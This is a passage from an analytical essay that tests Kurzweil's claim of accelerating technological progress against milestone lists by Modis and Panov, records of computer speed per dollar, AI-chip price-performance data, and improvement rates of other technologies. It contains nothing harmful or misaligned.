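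Some of the pattern may come from the binning. If each bin is twice as wide as the next, the milestones taken from them will tend to be spaced by a factor of two, whatever events the bins contain. Modis says his choice of bins was not arbitrary, because he first saw the clusters on graphs with ordinary time scales, but the binning could still have made the finished list more regular.

The recent dates are a bigger problem, because claims about recent decades rest largely on Modis's own judgement. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's dealt with the twentieth century, so Modis added a thirteenth list of his own. In his published data, the milestones for 1950 (DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy) and 1995 appear only on that list. Boyer's list has an entry for 1900, but Modis supplied the date.

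In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes his own list of turning points as guesses heavily influenced by the other twelve lists. He also mentions that one source was an assignment a biology professor posted online for a class.

### Korotayev's curve

Korotayev turned the gaps into rates, a step he credits to the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Dividing one by the gap in years gives the number of shifts per year, so a gap of fifty years gives a rate of 0.02. Kurzweil's claim is about this paradigm-shift rate.

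Korotayev then searched for the formula that best matched the rates from Modis's list. With t as the calendar year, he found

shifts per year = 2.054/(2029 − t).

The curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation (R² = 0.999). It gives rates of about one shift per century at 200 years before 2029, one per millennium at 2,000 years before, and one per billion years at 2 billion years before.

Panov had meanwhile compiled a list of twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He and Modis did not know of each other's work and shared no sources; most of Panov's were in Russian. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Yet Korotayev found almost the same curve for Panov's list, with a numerator of 1.886 and a final date of 2027.

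This is hyperbolic growth. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, even though his book has, a few pages after the Countdown charts, a picture of a mathematical singularity with the same shape as his data.

On this curve the rate doubles each time half the remaining years to 2029 have passed.

| Year | Years per shift | Years until the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1829 | 97 | 100 |
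| 1929 | 49 | 50 |
| 1989 | 19 | 20 |
| 2001 | 14 | 14 |
| 2009 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 2019 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 2027 | 1.0 | 1 |

On the curve, the rate doubles in exactly ten years only once, between 2009 and 2019. Kurzweil's "approximately" every decade is a fair description of the curve in 2001, when the doubling time was fourteen years. But the curve does not support his forecast of a thousandfold faster rate by 2100, because the rate becomes infinite seventy years before then. A steady ten-year doubling would also not look straight on Kurzweil's chart. It implies a gap of some 4,000 years for 1900, as calculated earlier, so the line would rise almost vertically.

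### What the close fit means

Almost any list with this kind of spacing would have an R² close to 0.999, so the high score doesn't prove a law of history. The events range in age from fifty years to ten billion. Over such a range, a gap half or twice as long as the trend predicts hardly affects the fit. In a later paper, Modis moved the domestication of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago, which would barely shift the dot on a chart of this scale.

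Korotayev's numerator of 2.054 also reflects only the spacing of the milestones, each of which is about twice as far from the final date as the next. If the factor were exactly two, algebra would give a rate of 2 divided by the years remaining.

The final date depends almost entirely on the last few gaps, because moving the end of the curve from 2029 to 3029 has a negligible effect on the fit to events a billion years ago. With the numerator fixed at 2.054, the gap after the Renaissance implies an end date of 2106, the gap after the Industrial Revolution 2032, the gap after modern physics 2003, and the gap after the transistor 2042. Panov applied a different method to his own list and got 2004.

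Korotayev also treats 2029 as a turning point rather than a date when progress becomes infinite. He expects the pace of change to decline over the long term after it, and thinks the slowdown began some decades before that. He argues by analogy with world population, which once followed the same formula, with nearly the same final date, but left it in the early 1970s and has grown more slowly since. The two lists themselves show no slowdown, since the curve fits them up to their last entries.

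If each gap equals the remaining time divided by 2.054, the milestones after 1995 should have come in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

### The milestones that did not arrive

Modis had made a similar test possible in 2002. He reasoned that a milestone is more important if it adds more complexity to the world, or if more time passes before the next one. He assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds inversely proportional to the time until the next. Despite the name, this "complexity" is the same quantity as Korotayev's rate, in different units.

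Modis fitted two curves to it, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. On the exponential curve, each gap is a little less than half the one before. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth, because the infinitely many future gaps add up to less than 26 years. The other curve is bell-shaped, like the yearly growth of an S-curve, so the gaps first shrink and then lengthen. The bell fitted slightly better, but he called the statistical case for it weak. The two curves gave very different forecasts.

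| Next milestone | Exponential | Bell-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

In 2012, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis 2024), first published in 2022, reported that none of the five milestones had appeared.

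Modis was judging his own forecast, and a supporter of the exponential curve could nominate the smartphone for 2009 and CRISPR gene editing for 2015. But by 2022 the curve predicted a new milestone every six days, each as important as nuclear energy or the Internet, and no one could list that many.

This failure counts against every hyperbolic reading of the milestones, including Korotayev's formula if taken literally. It does not refute Kurzweil's account, in which the rate of progress never becomes infinite.

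### Artificial intelligence joins the list

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts AI as the next milestone and dates it to 2023. That is 28 years after 1995, whereas the exponential forecast was about 14 years and the bell-shaped forecast about 38.

For this paper Modis kept only human history, from the domestication of fire onwards, and reduced 128 dated events to 14 milestones. His main sources were lists by Sagan, by Boyer, and by Modis and a colleague, plus one generated by ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and two suggested an event or two after seeing his list. These sources are less independent than the thirteen he used in 2002.

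He fitted a new bell-shaped curve, which peaks at about the time of AI. On this curve, the next milestone is due around 2050 to 2052 and the one after that between 2085 and 2092. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) repeats the forecast of about 2050.

Modis's theoretical reason for expecting a bell curve comes from physics. Cream resting on coffee is easy to describe, and so is a fully mixed cup, but the swirls in between are complicated. Modis argues that the complexity of societies similarly peaks as disorder increases. However, the Earth constantly receives energy from the sun, unlike a cup of coffee left alone, so its civilizations need not run down in the same way. Modis concedes that his formula linking disorder and complexity does not hold rigorously in general.

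None of the data falls in the declining half of the bell curve. Every gap between turning points since the Renaissance has been shorter than the one before it or the same length, so the lists don't yet show a slowdown. They do show signs that the acceleration has weakened. On the exponential curve, each gap would be shorter than the last by a constant factor. On the 2026 list, the gap after the Renaissance is 3.2 times shorter than the one before it, but the factors for the next four gaps are 2.8, 2.2, 1.0 and 1.6.

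The date of the peak is also very uncertain. In 2002 Modis applied his method to thirteen transitions chosen by Richard Coren and got a peak around 1860 instead of 1990. He called the agreement exceptionally good, though perhaps due to luck. A difference of 130 years is negligible on the time scale of the universe, but it is far too large for a forecast about the present century.

### The ten-year doubling against the gaps

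Kurzweil's claim can be checked against the table in Modis's 2026 paper. The last column below starts from the 46-year gap after 1903 and halves it every decade.

| Milestone | Year | Years to the next | If gaps halved every decade from 1903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 1513 | 287 | |
| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 | |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars, aircraft | 1903 | 46 | 46 years |
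| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 1.9 years |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 4 weeks |
| Artificial intelligence, big data, social media | 2023 | not yet known | |

If the rate of progress had doubled every decade, the gaps between turning points would have become nearly 600 times shorter between 1903 and 1995, but they became only 1.6 times shorter. From 1513 to 1995 the gaps became ten times shorter, halving every 144 years on average. They shrank fastest from 1949 to 1995, at a rate of one halving every 64 years, but that figure depends on a single pair of gaps.

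Modis's other sets of dates show a similar pattern. The larger set in the 2025 paper has gaps of 311, 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, so since 1896 the gaps have taken about a century to halve. The 2002 list has gaps of 50 and 45 years in the twentieth century, and Modis wrote at the time that complexity had grown at a "rather constant rate" in that century, "contrary to what one may have expected". He placed the sharpest acceleration much earlier, around the time of the steam engine.

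A list of smaller milestones would have shorter gaps in every period, but its halving time would be about the same as long as the compiler applied the same standard throughout. This matters because a supporter of Kurzweil might object that these milestones are too large. Modis's gap of 28 years certainly doesn't measure Kurzweil's paradigm shifts, which he thought took only a few years by 2001. But for the halving time to be ten years, small events would have to have become a thousand times more frequent in a century while large ones barely doubled in frequency.

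Five gaps are enough to rule out a thousandfold change but too few to measure a halving time precisely. Moving one milestone by a decade would change the figures noticeably.

### Memory and the choice of events

Modis himself raised the most basic doubt about such lists. Under the heading "Playing the Devil's Advocate" in the 2012 paper, he asks whether there has been any acceleration at all. People know more about recent events than distant ones, and fewer events stand out the further back they look. This alone, he writes, "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern". As an example, he cites an acquaintance who told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on the list. Modis doubted that anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. His lists from 2025 and 2026, however, include social media, in the same entry as AI.

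In 2025 Modis answered his own objection. He argues that the greatest events, such as the domestication of fire, are unlikely to be forgotten. His forecasts, he adds, depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short and too well documented for anything comparable to have been forgotten. He also thinks it unlikely that a recent milestone has gone unnoticed, because people recognized the importance of the Internet and AI immediately.

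This answers the objection that events have been forgotten, but not that they have come to seem less important. Modis's list has no separate entry for Newton's laws of motion, which fall in the 287-year gap after the Renaissance. A scholar in 1800 would almost certainly have included them, and perhaps several other discoveries that now seem like parts of one scientific revolution. In three centuries, people may likewise merge the transistor, the Internet and AI into a single milestone called computing.

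Korotayev does not discuss this bias directly, but he partly answers it by pointing to the agreement between Modis and Panov. He writes that he had serious doubts about both lists, and many complaints about their choice of events and dates, until he found that the two men had produced the same curve while working separately from different sources. Their agreement makes it unlikely that either man's personal taste created the pattern, but it does not rule out a bias they shared. Both lived around the year 2000 and relied on fossil and historical records that become thinner with age. Anyone who lists about the same number of events for each successive period of the past, while making the periods longer as the evidence thins, will produce a hyperbola that ends near the date of writing.

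However, most of the lists Modis collected ended before the twentieth century, so enthusiasm for computer-age inventions does not explain why their events become more closely spaced between the origin of life and the Renaissance. Those lists cannot show whether the trend continued after they ended.

Kevin Kelly makes a related objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his blog The Technium. He argues that if someone in Benjamin Franklin's day had drawn the Countdown chart, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that a chart drawn in 3006 will put it just after 3006. Any chart that measures time back from the present on a logarithmic scale does this if its line slopes down, because the gaps between events shrink towards zero as the axis approaches the present.

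Kelly's argument works against Drum's extended line but only partly against Korotayev, who estimated the end date from the data instead of assuming that the curve ends in the present. A scholar in 1800 who used the same formula and Modis's list up to the steam engine would have got a date around 2100, because of the gap after the Renaissance. To get a date near 1800, the scholar would have needed extra milestones from the eighteenth century. Kelly's objection therefore depends on the one about memory, because the singularity will always seem near if every generation overrates its own inventions.

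Some evidence suggests that they do. Korotayev notes that Henry Adams, whose coal figures appeared earlier, tried in 1909 to calculate such a date from history. One version of his calculation gave 1921, only twelve years ahead, and another gave 2025. The date also moves later when the list is updated. Korotayev's formula gives a date around 2052 instead of 2029 when applied to the 28 years from the Internet to AI.

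If memory distorts these lists, it makes the recent gaps look too short compared with the old ones. The true acceleration would then be slower than Modis's dates suggest, and the halving time even longer than a century.

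## Computer speed per dollar since 1900

Measuring computer speed per dollar takes less judgment than deciding which events count as turning points, because anyone can time a machine on a calculation and look up its price. Kurzweil also gave his most exact figures for computing, including a forecast for 2023 that can now be checked.

### Forty-nine machines and a formula

The 49 machines that Kurzweil plotted begin with the equipment of the 1890 US census. He measured each one's speed in instructions per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, and summed up their shrinking doubling times in the formula that appeared earlier:

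log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

The slope of the curve gives the doubling time. In 1900 the base-10 logarithm of speed per dollar rises by 6 × ln(3.4)/100 a year, or about 0.073. A doubling adds 0.301 to the logarithm, so at that rate it takes about 4.1 years. The slope increases 3.4-fold per century, so the doubling time falls by the same factor.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
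|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 50 million billion | 0.9 |

On this curve, the growth rate doubles about every 57 years, compared with the 44 years implied by Kurzweil's rounded doubling times. So even if the curve fits the machines perfectly, the acceleration is nearly six times slower than the strong reading of his claim requires. Computing easily meets the weaker reading, which requires only that the yearly *gain* double each decade, but most technologies improve far more slowly than computers.

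### The break in the 1940s

In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (1999), the Microsoft researcher Jim Gray estimated that computer performance per dollar doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after 1985. Measured from the middle of each period, the growth rate itself doubled about every 24 years. It accelerated faster than Kurzweil's curve shows, but still much more slowly than if it had doubled every decade.

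Gray attributed the yearly doubling to both hardware and software. He estimated that hardware improved by 60 percent a year and software by 40 percent, for a combined factor of 2.24 a year. At 60 percent a year, hardware alone doubles in about eighteen months.

The economist William Nordhaus (2007) assembled a much larger record of 253 devices in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He measured speed relative to calculation by hand, roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in eighty. He used addition times for the oldest machines, a formula based on tests of real tasks for computers up to about 1975, and modern benchmark programs after that. He added running costs to the purchase price.

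Chaining different measures together over such a long period could easily introduce errors, so to check the index, Nordhaus had a colleague run simple additions and multiplications on a modern Dell computer. By this test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, close to the chained index's figure of 410 billion.

| | Early period | Middle period | Latest period |
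|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 3 years (1910–1950) | 2 years (1950–1966) | 1 year (by 2001) |
| Gray | 7 years (1890–1960) | 2.3 years (1955–1985) | 1 year (1985–1999) |
| Nordhaus | about 23 years (before the 1940s) | 1.9 years (1945–1980) | 1.1 years (1980–2006) |

(Nordhaus gives logarithmic growth rates of about 3, 37 and 64 percent a year, and the table converts them into doubling times.)

The three records are similar for the late twentieth century but differ widely for the early part. Nordhaus found that computing before the Second World War improved at about the same rate as the rest of the economy. He estimates that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten in total. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion averaged 75 seconds on the addition problems, while the US Army's best operator of an electric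 calculator averaged 120.

Kurzweil's formula, by contrast, has speed per dollar rising about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. Its starting point looks much too low. A 1909 test by the Burroughs company found that a clerk with an adding machine was about six times as fast as one without. That is about 0.04 instructions per second by Nordhaus's conversion. To lie on Kurzweil's curve, such a machine would have had to cost about $800,000 in 2000 dollars, roughly a century's pay for the eight-dollar-a-week clerk in the Burroughs test. Nordhaus warns that estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, but that is far too little to explain the discrepancy.

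Progress in Nordhaus's data also sped up unevenly. His statistical test found a sharp break at about 1944, when engineers moved from mechanical calculators to electronic machines. Progress was fastest from 1945 to 1955 and from 1985 to 1995. In the 1970s it slowed to 22 percent a year, a doubling time of just over three years, and he could not explain why.

The break in the 1940s fits Kurzweil's theory that progress speeds up when a new paradigm replaces an old one, but the acceleration after 1985 does not. Nordhaus points out that this acceleration happened within a single technology, using a basic computer design from 1946 and microprocessors descended from a 1971 Intel chip.

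Doubling times are less certain than they look because they depend on the choice of benchmark. For 1992 to 2002, speed per dollar grew by 62 percent a year on Nordhaus's own index, a doubling time of thirteen months, but by 52 percent a year on a benchmark from the magazine *PC World*, a doubling time of sixteen months. Measurements that differ this much are too imprecise to establish whether the doubling time has fallen from fourteen months to twelve.

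### Which kind of curve fits best

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) is the most careful test of the shape of growth. It uses six series collected earlier by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, which cover data storage, data transmission and calculation, each measured with and without cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Only record-breaking devices count, so overpriced machines don't lower the trend.

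Koh and Magee had drawn straight lines through the logarithms, which assumes exponential growth. It also assumes that each data point is independent of its neighbours. That is rarely true of technology, since a device that is ahead of the trend usually has a successor that is ahead of it too. Nagy and colleagues allowed for this by letting errors that lie close together in time resemble each other. They also replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

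y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the starting level and the speed, and λ sets the shape of the curve. Growth becomes exponential as λ approaches zero, is slower than exponential if λ is positive, and is hyperbolic if λ is negative. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. For example, a doubling time of four years in 1900 that fell by 0.03 years annually would reach zero in 2033.

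In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, doubling times shortened from 1900 to 1950 and again from 1950 to 2000, and a plain exponential could not account for the data. This is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that growth in information technology sped up over the long run. It counts against the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson's claim, in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), that computing power tends to follow a "pure exponential" as one technology takes over from another. Jurvetson also observed that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars noticeably disturbed the long-term trend, which is compatible with either view.

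Nagy and colleagues then tried two more curves, Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a break. A computer chose the date of the break so that nobody could pick a convenient one. Because a more complicated formula nearly always fits better, they scored the curves with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalizes each adjustable number.

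The two-stage exponential scored better than the hyperbolic curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbolic curve in four of them. The differences were too small to show which curve fits best. The three curves are close together over the historical data but diverge widely when extended a few decades. Even for the hyperbolic curve, the estimated dates of the singularity were too uncertain to be useful.

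If growth is hyperbolic or double exponential, doubling times should keep shrinking. If the growth rate rose once and has been steady since, as Nordhaus's data partly suggest, the doubling time should stay where it is. Nagy and colleagues disliked using this two-stage curve for forecasting, because there is no reason to think a trend that has changed once will not change again. Only more years of data could show which of the three explanations is right.

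### Moore's law and Tuomi's objection

Kurzweil treats Moore's law as the latest part of a much longer trend, but the term has had several meanings. Ilkka Tuomi traced the law's history in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* and concluded that none of the common versions matched the data.

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. A chip with too few components wasted money on packaging, while one with too many was likely to have a defect. Moore estimated that the best number had been about ten in 1962 and was fifty in 1965, and he expected it to double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975.

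In 1975 Gordon Moore switched to counting components on the most complex chips that anyone could make, and predicted that the count would soon double only every two years. During the 1980s people began to say that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every eighteen months. In the 1990s they applied the same figure to the power of microprocessors, and then to computing power at a fixed price.

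Tuomi thinks Moore's law survived because its supporters could choose the version and the data that suited them, and he finds an example in Moore's own work. By 1975 chips had grown about twentyfold in area and components had become about 32 times denser, which explains a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Moore credited a further factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness" to reach 64,000 components. But his example chip stored only 16,384 bits, and he plotted it at about 32,000 components in his own chart.

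This is sloppy, but it makes little difference to the growth rate. Going from one component in 1959 to 65,000 in 1975 takes sixteen doublings, or one every twelve months. Going from one to 16,384 takes fourteen, or one every fourteen months. The changes of definition are more serious, because a count of components does not measure how much computing a dollar buys. Moore also took the cost of building chip factories for granted. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's 2004 estimate that this cost was doubling every three years.

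The economist Arnold Kling concluded from Tuomi's article that the real doubling time might be closer to three years, whichever version of the law one chose, and noted how much this mattered for Kurzweil's forecasts. From 2001 to 2023, doubling every three years gives a 160-fold improvement, while doubling every year gives a factor of four million.

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi by comparing two computers. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the comparison. In 1967 Kurzweil had used a computer at MIT that cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions per second. He had recently paid $2,000 for one that ran a billion. He wrote that if Tuomi was right, these machines had never existed, and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology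 "is flat (i.e., linear)".

Tuomi never claimed that, as MIRI points out. He used "exponential" strictly, to mean growth at a constant percentage rate, and argued that the data did not show such growth. Kurzweil used the word much more loosely.

Still, Kurzweil's example does answer Kling. Speed rose 4,000-fold over about 36 years, a doubling every three years, while the price fell by a factor of more than a thousand. Speed per dollar therefore doubled about every 1.6 years, before any correction for inflation. The example can't show whether the doubling time was getting shorter, because two machines give only an average.

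Much of the disagreement probably comes from what people mean by a computer's price. In official US statistics, computer prices fell by 23 percent a year relative to other prices between 1969 and 2004, on Nordhaus's logarithmic scale. At that rate, computing per dollar doubles every three years, the figure Kling mentions. Nordhaus's own price index fell by 50 to 58 percent a year, which means a doubling every 14 to 17 months.

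Nordhaus gives two likely reasons. The official figures track a computer's parts and features instead of its speed on a task, and a modern computer does much more than compute. In late 2005, a Dell desktop cost $809, of which $218 was for the processor. The rest was for drives, ports, software and a case, whose prices had not fallen nearly as fast. The price of computation is the right measure for Kurzweil's purposes, but the slower rate in the official figures is closer to what buyers of whole computers experienced.

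### After 2001

Kurzweil's formula predicts that the doubling time falls from 1.2 years in 2001 to 1.0 in 2015 and 0.9 in 2025. For more than a decade, the data could not have shown this to be wrong. When MIRI updated the record in 2014, it found that computation per dollar was still growing exponentially, and a change from 1.2 years to 1.0 would have been almost impossible to detect.

By then, however, one of the main sources of growth had ended. Kurzweil had explained in 2001 that shrinking transistors increased computing power in two ways. Twice as many fitted on a chip every two years, and the circuits also ran twice as fast because electrons had less distance to travel. Computing power therefore quadrupled every two years, or doubled every year. But clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Manufacturers kept adding transistors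 and used them to put several processors on one chip. By Kurzweil's reasoning, losing the gain in speed should have lengthened the doubling time from one year to about two.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil included a chart that showed clock speed rising exponentially until 2016, based on a projection from a 2002 industry roadmap. MIRI notes that actual speeds fell far short of the projection.

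Progress in memory slowed as well. For twenty years the makers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years, a doubling time of eighteen months. From 1998 capacity took two years to double, and between 2006 and 2010 it took four. The price of SRAM, a faster and more expensive kind of memory, fell very quickly in the 1980s and more slowly after that.

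Hard drives followed their trend for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat. The floods show that even a thirty-year trend can depend on a fairly small number of factories.

Records that run past 2014 show a slowdown in ordinary computing. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) counted new types of chips and computing rented over the internet as well as conventional processors. They found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, but the decline had slowed since the mid-2010s. Rik Blok began recording the prices of computer parts in the 1990s and updated his figures, published in *Trends in Computing (2011)*, until 2021. In 2025, he wrote that the figures were already showing a "dramatic slowdown" by 2021.

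### Chips for AI

Kurzweil expected a new paradigm to take over when this happened. The closest thing to one has been the graphics processor, or GPU, which its makers designed for video games and later adapted for AI. A GPU has thousands of small processing units that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. GPUs are still integrated circuits, so they belong to Kurzweil's fifth paradigm, but they are a real change of method.

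The research group Epoch AI calculated the performance per dollar of 24 kinds of AI chip bought from 2023 through 2025. It weighted each chip by how much people spent on it and corrected for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of 0.9 years for this period, well below that range.

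Three years is a short time, and growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, which accounted for about four-fifths of spending by the end of 2025. The doubling alone is weak support for Kurzweil, because the slow growth before it was part of the same chip cycle.

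A longer comparison gives the same average. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip is about 37 times as cost-effective as the 2016 P100. That works out to a doubling every 1.7 years.

Chip speed alone has grown faster. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers products from the mid-2000s to 2025.

| Measure, Nvidia datacenter chips | Doubling time in years |
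|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 1.43 |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 1.67 |
| Speed with 64-bit numbers | 2.05 to 3.79 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 |
| Price at release | 5.03 |
| Power consumption | about 15 |

Speed per dollar grows more slowly than speed because the chips keep getting more expensive. At 16 bits, speed doubles 0.70 times a year and price 0.20 times, so speed per dollar doubles 0.50 times a year, or once every two years. At 32 bits, the same calculation gives one doubling every two and a half years. These figures are rough because the price trend starts a decade before Nvidia added dedicated 16-bit circuits in 2016.

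Memory size and bandwidth per dollar improve much more slowly, doubling only about once every ten years by this estimate, and many programs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

A processor can work faster when its numbers have fewer bits and are therefore less precise. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, while neural networks can use 16, 8 or even 4. Nvidia also added circuits in 2017 that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The first version performed 64 multiplications and 64 additions in a single step. Much of the recent progress therefore comes from building chips for one kind of work, and users who need 64-bit precision have gained far less.

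Measuring newer chips with shorter numbers can also make progress look faster than it is. Nvidia's supporters speak of "Huang's law", named after the company's chief executive, but they compare 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Chips cannot keep gaining speed this way for long, because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more.

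Gray's yearly doubling included better software, while Epoch AI counted only the chips' theoretical peak performance, so comparing the two overstates the slowdown. Gray's figure for hardware alone was about 1.5 years, so the 1.7 years for AI chips is only slightly slower than hardware progress in the 1990s. But it is well short of the further acceleration that Kurzweil's curve requires.

### The forecast for 2023

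Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain in about 2023. In the 2001 essay, he estimated the brain's power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved the estimate to 10¹⁶ and kept the date. Both estimates fit his formula, which passes 10¹⁶ around the beginning of 2023 and 2 × 10¹⁶ towards the end of that year.

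Comparing this with Epoch AI's figures requires putting both in the same units. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that using shorter numbers doesn't inflate the chip's measured speed. Dividing the result by 16 converts it to 16-bit operations per second. Epoch AI uses 2025 dollars, while Kurzweil gives no base year. If he meant dollars from about 2000, each bought roughly as much as $1.90 did in 2025, so converting Epoch AI's figures to his dollars raises them by about 90 percent.

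| Per second, per $1,000 | Start of 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-operations, 2025 dollars | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 16-bit operations, 2025 dollars | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 8.8 × 10¹³ |
| 16-bit operations, 2000 dollars | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Formula divided by actual | about 160 | about 650 |

The forecast for 2023 was therefore about 160 times too high, and the gap quadrupled in the next three years. The error looks smaller when measured in time. Computer speed per dollar at the start of 2023 matched the formula's forecast for 2016, a delay of seven years. At the end of 2025, it matched the forecast for 2017, a delay of nearly nine years. By then, 10¹⁶ operations per second cost about $114,000 in current dollars, for the chips alone.

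The gap remains under other choices of unit. Counting 8-bit operations reduces the 2023 gap to a factor of about 80. Counting 4-bit operations, the most generous choice today's chips allow, leaves a factor of about 165 at the end of 2025. Google's TPU v6e was the best value among the chips that Epoch AI singles out, but at 16 bits it still falls short of the formula for the end of 2025 by a factor of about 260. That figure understates the gap, because it uses what Google paid its suppliers instead of a market price.

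Other adjustments would widen the gap. Kurzweil counted neural network connections, each of which needs a multiplication followed by an addition, and chipmakers count those as two operations. He also priced whole machines, while the chip prices leave out the rest of the server. Finally, few programs get near a chip's theoretical peak speed.

Nvidia's large profit margins also make computing more expensive than the technology alone would require. Engineers may therefore not be to blame for the shortfall, but Kurzweil's forecast was about how much computing a dollar would buy.

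AI chips should be compared with Kurzweil's full forecast, because they are the cheap, specialized hardware he had in mind. He wrote in a note to his 2001 essay that the figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations of a neural network, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. The best defence of the forecast is to divide it by 100 to remove this assumption, which gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ for 2023, less than twice the actual figure for AI chips. But by the end of 2025 the chips had fallen behind even this reduced forecast, by a factor of six or seven.

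Part of the error was there from the beginning. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that computers were gaining a million instructions per second per $1,000 every day. If speed per dollar was also doubling every year, $1,000 must have bought about 530 million instructions per second at the time. His formula gives 4.5 billion for the start of that year, more than eight times as much.

Compared with the lower figure, the AI chips of early 2023 provided about 125,000 times as much speed per dollar, which works out to one doubling every sixteen months over 22 years. That matches the doubling time Kurzweil gave in 2024, even though the comparison starts with general-purpose computers and ends with the peak speed of specialized chips. This is far faster than progress in almost any other technology, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. Under his formula, progress should have sped up since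 then.

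## How fast other technologies improve and spread

Kurzweil's claim is about technical progress as a whole, so it also has to fit technologies that have little to do with computers.

### From optical fibre to electric motors

In the records of 62 technologies used in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), products as ordinary as beer got cheaper by a roughly constant percentage a year, as computers did. Computers stand out only because their prices fell by a much larger percentage. The paper quotes Bill Gates's remark that exponential improvement is rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model", and disputes only the claim that it is rare.

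Christopher Magee of MIT and his colleagues measured how much rates of improvement differ between technologies. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) lists the group's results for 28 technologies. The table shows ten of them, with doubling times calculated from the rates.

| Technology | Improvement per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Optical data transmission | 65.1% | 1.1 |
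| Wireless data transmission | 50.4% | 1.4 |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | 47.5% | 1.5 |
| Integrated-circuit processors | 36.3% | 1.9 |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% | 2.4 |
| Aircraft transport | 12.2% | 5.7 |
| Solar power | 9.5% | 7.3 |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 9.9 |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 12 |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 22 |

The median improvement rate of the 28 technologies is about 15 percent a year, a doubling time of four and a half years. Processors improve more than twice as fast as the median and almost twelve times as fast as electric motors.

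These figures support the weaker reading of Kurzweil's claim, since 24 of the 28 technologies meet the required rate of about 7 percent a year. But nearly half the list is electronics and imaging. Food production, which matters more to most people than optical fibre, improves much more slowly. Barry and colleagues found that the yield of hybrid corn per acre rose by only 1.2 to 2.4 percent a year over three decades, a rate at which it would take 29 to 58 years to double.

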